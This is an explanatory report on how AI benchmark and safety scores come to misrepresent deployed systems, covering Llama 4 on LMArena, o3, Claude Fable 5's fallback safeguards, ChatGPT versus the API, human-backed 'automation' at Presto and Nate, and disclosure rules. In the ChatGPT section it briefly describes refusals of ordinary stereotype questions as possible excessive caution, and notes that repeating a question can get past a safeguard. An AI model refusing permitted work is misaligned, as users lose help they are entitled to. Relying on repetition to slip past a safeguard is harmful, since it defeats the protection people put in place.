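LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, rates models using votes between pairs of them. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417. This put Maverick second, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the rated model was different from the one people could download. LMArena added the released version, and by 12 April The Decoder found it in 32nd place.

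The fall in rank sounds worse than it may have been. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model rated $d$ points above another wins a share of votes equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of the time. Neighbouring models often differed only slightly, and some older systems ranked above widely used newer ones. Still, the comparison between the two versions is fairly clean, because the same site collected the same kind of votes on both.

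LMArena published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 contests involving the customised experimental model. The model's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the model dropped from second to fifth. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of its lead over the released version. The experimental model may also have differed in other ways that voters liked.

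In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that "Meta should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also changed its policies. Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, also quoted by Willison, attributes the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", and the model's name on the leaderboard ended in "Experimental". As heise online points out, LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions at the time, but readers had no notice that the score did not come from the freely available model.

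Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions. He said users were reporting uneven quality because hosting services were still setting the model up. That could explain the released model's poor answers in its first days, but the advertised rating would still have been earned by a different version. According to Forlini, Meta also denied artificially boosting its scores, but its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later said the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

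In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 Meta models that LMArena had tested privately in the month before the Llama 4 release. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best rating benefits from luck as well as quality. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will overstate that version's true level by about 20 points on average, even if the developer releases that same version. Releasing a different version adds a second error, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available through a developer's API. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Their evidence shows that a developer could select in this way, but not that Meta chose the 1417 model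 from the 27 because of its rating.

### o3 before and after release

OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Outsiders then measured much lower scores than those from the preview.

| Test | Preview | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, lower compute setting | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, higher compute setting | 88% | 53% |
| FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |

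ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, measured the scores in the first two rows, before and after release. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the preview and the released o3 that OpenAI confirmed or described. The released o3 was a different model. It could process images, whereas the preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It had less computing power per question than the preview, so "lower" and "higher" in the table refer to different amounts for each model. The preview's training data had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but OpenAI had not directly trained the released model on that dataset.

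Any of these could have lowered the score, and the two results can't separate their effects. To find out how much the training data contributed, someone would need to test a version of the preview without that data, using the same computing power. The comparison does show buyers that, on this test, the product solved far fewer problems than the system OpenAI had shown in December.

At its highest reasoning setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Of those answers, 82% were correct, compared with the preview's 88%, but counting the missing answers as failures lowers the released model's score to about 30%. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard because the tasks answered first tended to be the easier ones. At the medium setting, o3 scored 53%, with seven missing answers counted as wrong. Excluding them would have raised the score to 57%.

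Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that OpenAI claimed more than 25% on FrontierMath for a prerelease version of o3, while Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10% for the released version. Epoch AI used a different number of problems, so the test changed as well as the model. A similar gap had appeared for the smaller o3-mini. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different part of the test. But in a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, it added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

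Both o3 figures predate the current version of FrontierMath. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the benchmark's problems because they contained errors. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. The old scores are a poor guide to current models' mathematical ability, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier.

### One name, two models

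Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of Claude Mythos 5. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The newsletter The Batch explains in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that a classifier screens each prompt before it reaches Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answers flagged prompts. API customers get a refusal unless they have switched on the same fallback.

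An outsider who tests Fable 5 has to decide whether to count the answers a fallback model gives when Fable 5 refuses. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, gives a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI also published scores that count every refusal as a failure, which lowered the GPQA result to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

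The two scores together reveal more than either does alone. Let $A$ be the share of all questions that Fable 5 itself answered correctly and $B$ the share that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in its place. Then

$$A + B = 93.18\%, \qquad A = 55.56\%, \qquad B = 37.62\%.$$

Opus 4.8 gave about two in five of the correct answers. It answered 37.62% of the questions correctly, so the safeguards must have diverted at least that share. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.38% of the questions, and was right on at least $55.56/62.38 \approx 89\%$ of those.

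The 93.18% score applies to someone who asks such questions in Anthropic's app, or through the API with the fallback on. A customer without the fallback would get a correct answer only 55.56% of the time. The score of 89% or more is Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it accepts, which exclude much of the biology and chemistry, so it isn't a fair average for science as a whole. None of the three scores measures safety. Counting a blocked exam question as a failure makes sense in a test of usefulness, but a misuse test would count blocking a dangerous request as a success.

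The problem barely shows in a broad average. On the Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But the safeguards diverted every task in ProgramBench, so a fallback score there would contain no work by Fable 5. How often users notice the safeguards depends on their subject. Artificial Analysis recorded the fallback on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic's figure was fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures are compatible because a benchmark full of graduate science differs from ordinary use, and a session can contain many prompts.

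Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, used a better comparison, scoring the models separately on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without its fallback model. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%. This removes the effect of the tasks diverted to the fallback and shows that Fable 5 has a clear lead over Opus 4.8. Over all tasks, including the fallback's work, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 24.0%. The evaluators had to search the logs to find which tasks had been diverted, because Anthropic's coding tool recorded model switches there and not in the answer.

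The results for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, show that newer versions still need both kinds of score. Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Test | Tasks with fallback help | Score with fallback | Those tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

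On SRE Bench, the system completed 60 of 262 tasks, or 23%. Fable 5.1 completed 28 of those without help from the older models, which is 11% of all the tasks and 42% of the 67 it attempted alone. With the older models' help, the system completed only 32 of the other 195, or 16%. The 42% figure may be high partly because the tasks Fable 5.1 attempted alone were easier.

For long tasks, it isn't clear which model did the work. The biology software company LatchBio found that in most of its benchmarks, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In a typical case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. If a fallback model then finishes the job, scoring the task as a success or a failure doesn't show that both models worked on it.

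Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 presents their capabilities in a single table. This is reasonable for tasks that the safeguards don't affect, since the underlying model is the same. For flagged tasks, a Mythos score describes a system that the general public can't use. The safeguards also change after release. The system card's changelog records that Anthropic updated the safeguard on AI development to hand requests to an Opus model. An outside score with the safeguards in place is therefore accurate only for the date of the test.

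The foundation behind ARC-AGI didn't test Fable 5 at all, because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days and the foundation declined to expose its private questions on those terms. Under such a requirement, testers must either risk losing the secrecy of their tests or forgo checking the released model.

### ChatGPT and the API

Most of the reruns described so far used the API, but far more people use these models through a chat window. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in, on 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. They submitted each question to the ChatGPT website and to the API, with and without web search, three times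 in each condition, and collected 4,812 responses within one week.

The table gives the accuracy of the answers and the share of prompts on which the three runs didn't all produce the same answer.

| Test | API accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy | API inconsistent | ChatGPT inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| BBQ, search | 77.8% | 75.9% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
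| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| SafetyBench, search | 80.6% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

Without search, ChatGPT was 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the API on BBQ and 2.6 points less accurate on SafetyBench (85.9% versus 88.5%). Only the SafetyBench difference was statistically significant. Encarnación and colleagues say ChatGPT was roughly half as likely to be correct on the same SafetyBench prompt, but this misreads an odds ratio of 0.53. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so when both systems are usually right, a large difference in odds can mean a small difference in accuracy.

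Search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by as much as 7.9 points for the API on SafetyBench. The API scored higher than ChatGPT on that benchmark without search, but 3.8 points lower when both used it. An evaluator who tested only the API without search would therefore have overestimated the SafetyBench score of ChatGPT with search by 4.1 points.

The search comparison comes closest to isolating a cause because, within each access route, the researchers changed one setting and kept the questions and model the same. It measures the effect of making search available, since the model didn't always use it. On BBQ, for example, only 32% of API responses with search enabled cited a source. The experiment doesn't show why search hurt, although the questions come with fixed answer options and can often be answered from the prompt alone.

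The ChatGPT website adds its own system prompt, moderation and interface, and may search differently from the API. The researchers left these differences in place because they wanted to test each route as people use it. Their result shows whether one route can stand in for the other, but it doesn't show whether the system prompt or any other single difference caused the gap. To find that out, they would have to run the API with ChatGPT's system prompt and then add the other parts one at a time, which only OpenAI could do completely.

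Some disagreement between the routes is ordinary randomness, and the repeated runs make it possible to estimate how much. For a given prompt, let $p_a$ and $q_a$ be the probabilities that the API and ChatGPT choose option $a$. Write $D_{\text{between}}$ for the probability that one answer from each route disagree, and $D_{\text{API}}$ and $D_{\text{chat}}$ for the probability that two answers from the same route disagree. Then

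$$D_{\text{between}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{API}} + D_{\text{chat}}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2.$$

The right side is zero only if both routes choose each option equally often. On BBQ without search, an API answer and a ChatGPT answer disagreed 13% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two API answers and 10% for two ChatGPT answers. The access route accounts for about 3.5 of those 13 percentage points. Across all four conditions, it accounts for 17% to 39% of the disagreement, and randomness within each route accounts for the rest. A tester who ran each prompt once would have mistaken most of that randomness for a difference between the API and ChatGPT.

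The written answers differed more than the chosen options did. Without search, 39.1% of the API's SafetyBench responses contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of ChatGPT's. With search on, the API and ChatGPT shared only about 4% of their cited web pages. An API test would therefore be a poor check of the sources ChatGPT gives its users, even where accuracy is nearly the same.

Encarnación and colleagues also argue that a safeguard is useless if repeating the question gets around it. They observed only six refusals, all on BBQ. These came from four prompts, three of which were refused in only one of three runs. BBQ's questions are about stereotypes and have correct answers among the options, so refusing them may be excessive caution rather than a working safeguard. Prompts that a model ought to refuse would be a better test, and the researchers acknowledge that these two benchmarks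 may not fully reveal differences in moderation. The study also covers only one model during one week, without the memory and personal settings of a logged-in account.

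## How do such scores come to be cited as the system's performance?

In the strictest form of substitution, a developer would have graders score expert answers or hand-picked outputs and publish the result as the deployed system's score. Nobody appears to have documented a major AI laboratory doing this with a safety score, but the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it never happens, because outsiders would struggle to detect it.

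Suppose the boiler company had graders read the engineers' answers and advertised "0% harmful replies in 1,000 tests". An excellent chatbot could get the same figure. If a consumer group measured 4%, the company could attribute the difference to different questions, graders, settings or software versions. To find out whose answers were graded, the group would need the graded texts and a record of who or what wrote them. Published reports seldom give that much detail. In a preliminary review of nine documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

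### People behind the automation rate

The closest documented case involves Presto, a restaurant technology company that sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the first version of Presto's own technology worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text. Workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer.

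Presto deployed this version from September 2022. In January 2023 it told investors that its product consistently achieved a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, meaning the share of orders that the restaurant's own staff had not touched. Presto also reported "automated order completion" of 95% to 99% at its largest customer, where the system ran on another company's technology. A more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

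The rates may have accurately described the service. Unlike an expert's answer that exists only in a test set, those orders did reach drivers. But investors wanted to know what the AI could do without paid workers, and the first version's rate without them was 0%. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A customer at the drive-through window could not notice the workers. The SEC had internal messages, including one from an executive who objected that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto explained in detail how it relied on people only after it learned of the investigation.

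US prosecutors make a similar allegation about Nate, a shopping app that claimed to complete online purchases automatically. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors made purchases by hand. The founder allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the rate, sometimes saying the data was a trade secret. These accusations date from April 2025 and are not court findings.

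Safety figures can also be hard to check. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' data, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) below 0.001%. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the attorney general alleged the company's figures were "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied this and settled in September 2024. By the 3/n rule, a test that found no such errors would need to cover about 300,000 independent summaries to support a rate that low, so a hospital could start by asking how many summaries the company had checked. The dispute is not evidence that anyone graded reference answers.

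### The Gemini video

A demonstration can also present selected outputs as normal use. On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which a person drew a duck and seemed to discuss it with the model in real time. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) recounts Bloomberg's reporting that Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. The trade magazine Assembly adds that researchers picked the best interactions and edited them together. The researchers used Gemini Ultra, which Google did not plan to release until the following year.

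*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post that Google published the same day, shows how much a prompt could help Gemini. Chen showed Gemini a picture of a fist, and Gemini described it as a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when Chen showed it all three hand positions together and hinted that this was a game. For a cup-shuffling puzzle, Chen first explained the format and worked through two swaps. Gemini then solved a third, but Chen wrote that it "won't always get this challenge right".

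Suppose a model succeeds on half of its attempts, and a film-maker records it attempting ten tasks five times each. The chance of getting at least one good take of every task, and so a flawless video, is $(1 - 0.5^5)^{10} \approx 73\%$. A live audience watching one attempt at each task would see all ten succeed only about once in 1,000 shows. Viewers can't tell from a finished video how many takes it needed.

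Google had disclosed some of the editing. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". A note in the description, visible only after clicking "more", added that Google had reduced delays and shortened the model's answers. Neither notice mentioned still images or typed prompts, but a link beside the note led to Chen's post. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" because the prompts and responses were genuine. Even so, a viewer who thought the video showed typical use would have expected the model to follow live video and speech.

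In 2024 the National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, opened an inquiry, and Google agreed to unlist its Gemini demonstration video and show it only with the explanatory post. Kelley Drye says the watchdog had no concerns about this arrangement. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) states that the division did not review the claims on their merits, so it did not rule that Google had misled anyone.

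### From a student thesis to an advertisement

People can also drop the conditions from a published number one at a time. Suppose the boiler company's technical report states that the chatbot gave safe advice on 96% of questions, with a footnote explaining that each prompt included the correct manual page. The press release calls the chatbot "96% safe". A researcher copies the figure into a table beside a rival's 93%, which came from a test without the manual. Both figures are accurate, but a reader concludes from them that the first chatbot is safer.

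The conditions behind a score often appear where few readers will look. Kim and colleagues' caption doesn't mention the answer key, OpenAI put its warning about error rates in crisis conversations in an addendum, and Llama 4 Maverick's leaderboard name included the word "Experimental".

*In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a complaint by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, traces an accuracy figure of 98.3% from a student project to an advertisement. For an undergraduate thesis, students in Norway trained a model, RoBERTa-academic-detector, to tell human-written research abstracts from abstracts written by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic and other text and posted all the results online with the model. Its accuracy on academic text was 98.3%.

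Workado, then called Content at Scale AI, used the students' model in a product for marketers and other writers. It didn't train the model further or test it on text like its customers'. Its website still advertised that the product could predict "with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated", and didn't mention that this figure applied only to academic text. It also listed Claude, Bard and GPT-4 among the sources the product could detect, although the students had trained the model only on ChatGPT text. The website even said that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia.

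The students' own results contradicted the claim. On a mixture of human and AI-generated non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts. Anyone who traced the claimed figure to its source could have seen these results. Workado settled, and the news site CyberScoop reports that it did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing.

The lower figures also apply only under certain conditions. The FTC's comparison of the detector to a coin toss is fair for AI-generated text but not for text in general. If the non-academic test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both figures come from the same run, the model must have classified about $2 \times 74.5 - 53.2 = 95.8\%$ of the human texts correctly, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right. Calling the product "a 53% accurate detector" would therefore omit a condition, as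 Workado did, but to the product's disadvantage.

### When a benchmark's name stands for an ability

The heading a developer puts a score under can also make the score seem to mean more than it does. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. They then compared the developers' labels with what each benchmark's creators said it measured.

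LiveCodeBench was the third most popular of the 231 benchmarks they found. Its creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text". Some of these are just loose headings, but a reader who sees a high score for "reasoning" may expect the model to be good at legal argument or medical diagnosis, which LiveCodeBench doesn't test.

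GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark, contains only chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%) questions. It was designed to provide hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise an AI whose answers they can't easily check. A good score shows that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in these three sciences, which is impressive but much narrower than general knowledge or reasoning.

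Warnings about a benchmark don't necessarily stop developers from using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam in release announcements came after the report. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so errors at that rate in those subjects would affect roughly 5% of all its questions. That could change the ranking of two models with similar scores, though it would matter little if their scores were far apart.

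Readers also have few scores to compare across companies. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Even the most popular, the maths test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. The 63.2% exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it gives a benchmark that one company mentioned once the same weight as a widely used one. The sample also includes models that produce images, audio or video, and coding tests, for example, don't apply to speech models.

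None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, where developers usually report such results, so the developers may still have tested for safety. But someone who reads only the announcement won't see the safety results or the conditions attached to them. News coverage may not provide this information either. Baack and colleagues cite an analysis by the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who found that reporters often take the industry's claims at face value, although a later study of three newspapers found less hype.

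### Which claims a safety result supports

A citation that names only the model leaves out most of what a harm rate describes. As Kaur points out, the rate also depends on how testers try to elicit harm, how they score responses, what kind of attacker they assume and how they sample.

Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and calculates what a clean run can establish. Suppose a system is either risky, with a harm rate of $p_u$, or acceptable, with half that rate, $p_s = p_u/2$. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harm, the odds that the system is the risky kind are multiplied by

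$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

With 520 prompts and a risky rate of 1%, the factor is about 0.07, so someone who started at a 50% chance that the system is risky should lower it to about 7%. If the risky rate is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%. If graders read reference answers instead, the factor is exactly 1, because the result doesn't depend on the system.

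The table gives the number of clean prompts that Kaur calculates for several claims.

| Claim | Risky rate 1% | Risky rate 0.1% | Risky rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds that the system is risky have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A risky system would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds have fallen to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have fallen to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

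These requirements are for interpreting a run with no failures, which even an acceptable system may rarely produce. A system with a 0.5% harm rate has only about a 7% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. A developer that planned a test around this table would therefore reject many systems that meet its own standard, unless it decided in advance how to interpret one or two failures.

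To claim that a new model is safer than the last one, a developer has to compare the two models' failure rates. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that fall only 22.6% of the time. It is harder still to show that a system cannot produce some dangerous output, because a single reproducible failure would disprove the claim, however many clean responses the developer had collected.

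A claim about safety in ordinary use requires test prompts that resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries and found that the test prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble what attackers write, but checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur says does not seem to exist.

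### Why developers publish short claims

A product announcement has to summarise, and few customers would read a launch post containing Kaur's proposed reporting form, which has 22 entries for each type of harm. Developers often publish the conditions somewhere, as Google did on the day of the Gemini video. They also can't control how others quote them. The Norwegian students put "academic" in their model's name and posted the unflattering results, but Workado still advertised the best number as if it applied to every kind of text.

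Short, familiar scores also have a practical use. A buyer choosing among 11 developers can't study 11 sets of test conditions, but a shared benchmark can quickly reveal a large difference. This works only if the developers report the same benchmark under similar conditions, and their 2025 announcements often made such comparisons difficult.

Brevity is a weaker excuse for leaving out a condition that would have fitted in the same sentence. Marketers would have seen from "98.3% on academic text" that the figure did not cover their work, and Presto could have added "without restaurant staff" after its 95%.

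## What must developers disclose about what was scored?

None of the main rules for advanced AI models expressly requires a developer to say who or what wrote the responses that graders scored. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because companies that sign it must give regulators samples of the inputs and outputs from each test. California requires less detail but bans misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Neither would probably apply to the boiler company, since both target developers of the most powerful models. If the company advertised a misleading safety score, it would face more legal risk from consumer-protection law.

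### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice from July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that enforcement was due to begin in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

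A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must describe the versions on offer, explain how their safeguards differ and include the system prompt. For each relevant evaluation, the company must explain how it ran and scored the test, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how scores varied between versions and settings.

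The company must also attach at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. An inspector could send the same inputs to the model and check whether it produces similar answers. But five samples could easily miss a partial substitution. If experts had written one in ten of the graded responses, five random samples would include at least one of theirs only about 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$). Reaching 95% would take 29 samples. The inspector would still have to recognise the experts' work, because the code doesn't require the company to label each response with its author.

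The code addresses more directly whether the test matches the product. Evaluations must have external validity, meaning their results can indicate how the model behaves outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Its testers must also match the expected conditions of use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

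The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The code always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the code gives public mental health as an example. The code applies to models, not to the finished products that other companies build with them.

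The public also sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check the samples, even if the regulator can.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, binding since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computing power used in training. They must publish a transparency report with each new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will help cause a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or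 over $1 billion in damage.

A developer could write such a summary without identifying the source of the graded responses, the exact model version or the number of prompts. But the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that knowingly presented biologists' cautious answers about pathogens as its model's own would probably break that ban. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which might protect an honest labelling mistake. The harm from bad advice about a household boiler would fall well below the law's threshold.

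New York's legislature originally wanted more detail. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 required large developers to keep safety test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Repeating a test requires knowing how the testers obtained the responses, so those records should have revealed any use of reference answers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and set a start date of 1 January 2027.

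### Voluntary guidance

US federal guidance on these tests is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published on 30 January 2026, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide called AI 800-2. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. NIST took comments until 31 March but doesn't appear to have issued a final version. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the January draft in its own guidance.

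The NIST centre behind the draft is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It opened another consultation on 24 November through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how to measure the help that people get from AI ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

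The International Network recommends that evaluators who adjust a test between runs record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could then see whether a score came from the first set of prompts or the twentieth. The Network also recommends checking automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample of responses.

But its guide is mainly about capabilities. It excludes refusal tests, tests of agents, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A harm rate measures a propensity, so the guide doesn't cover the figure that matters most to the boiler company's customers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the NIST draft also concentrates on capabilities.

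NIST released separate draft templates for public documentation of AI systems in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. A standard template could make omissions easier to notice, because readers would know where to look for the information. The White House was less open about the voluntary framework for testing advanced models that it finalised in August. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it.

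STREAM, a more specific reporting standard that researchers published in August 2025, applies to tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to identify the model versions they tested, the active safeguards and the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities. It also covers grading and statistical uncertainty. Developers who follow it report the model's performance separately from the human baseline, so readers are less likely to mistake an expert's score for the model's.

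| Rule | Status | Source of the graded responses | Match between tested and released system | Who gets the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | No explicit label, but random samples of inputs and outputs | Versions, safeguards, settings and differences from real use | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No specific requirement, but a ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk | No specific requirement | The public gets a summary |
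| STREAM | Voluntary | Separate results for the model and for people | Versions and active safeguards | Readers of the developer's report |

### What developers and leaderboards disclose

OpenAI answered several of these questions in a few lines of its October 2025 addendum on crisis conversations. It identified two dated versions of ChatGPT's default model, from 15 August and 3 October, and explained that language models graded the "completions", meaning text that the tested model had written. It marked the August model's emotional reliance and mental health scores as retrospective because those tests did not exist when that model launched.

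For the scores on disallowed content, however, the addendum gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error. Without the number of prompts, a reader can't tell a small change from chance. If two models score $p_1$ and $p_2$ on independent samples of $n$ prompts each, the 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5% between the two versions. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points, so a fall of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 prompts, the margin would be about 0.7 points, and the fall would probably be real.

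The same document does give a size for SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions. The model's rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%, with a margin of about 2.2 points, so a reader can conclude that the newer version probably did get worse. (The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. Since both models answered the same questions, the true margin is probably narrower.)

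A model's name doesn't always identify a fixed version. Willison warned in March 2025 that building software on "chatgpt-4o-latest" was risky because OpenAI tended to change the model behind that name without notice. OpenAI said it planned to offer the latest changes in a dated version as well. When Encarnación and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the API, they used "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" and collected every response within one week to limit the effect of such changes. If a disclosure identifies a model only by a "latest" name, it should also give the test dates.

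Anthropic has disclosed that older Claude models wrote the earlier replies in its crisis tests and that the tests ran without Claude's system prompt. For its 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro results, Google disclosed the model's identifier and said that each score came from single attempts, without a majority vote. These disclosures cover different test conditions, so a reader comparing the three companies still has to search each one's notes for the missing conditions.

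LMArena could enforce its expectations more directly because it controls its leaderboard. After the confusion over Meta's customised Llama 4 model, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena promised to update the policy to support fair and reproducible evaluations.

### When an accuracy claim needs evidence

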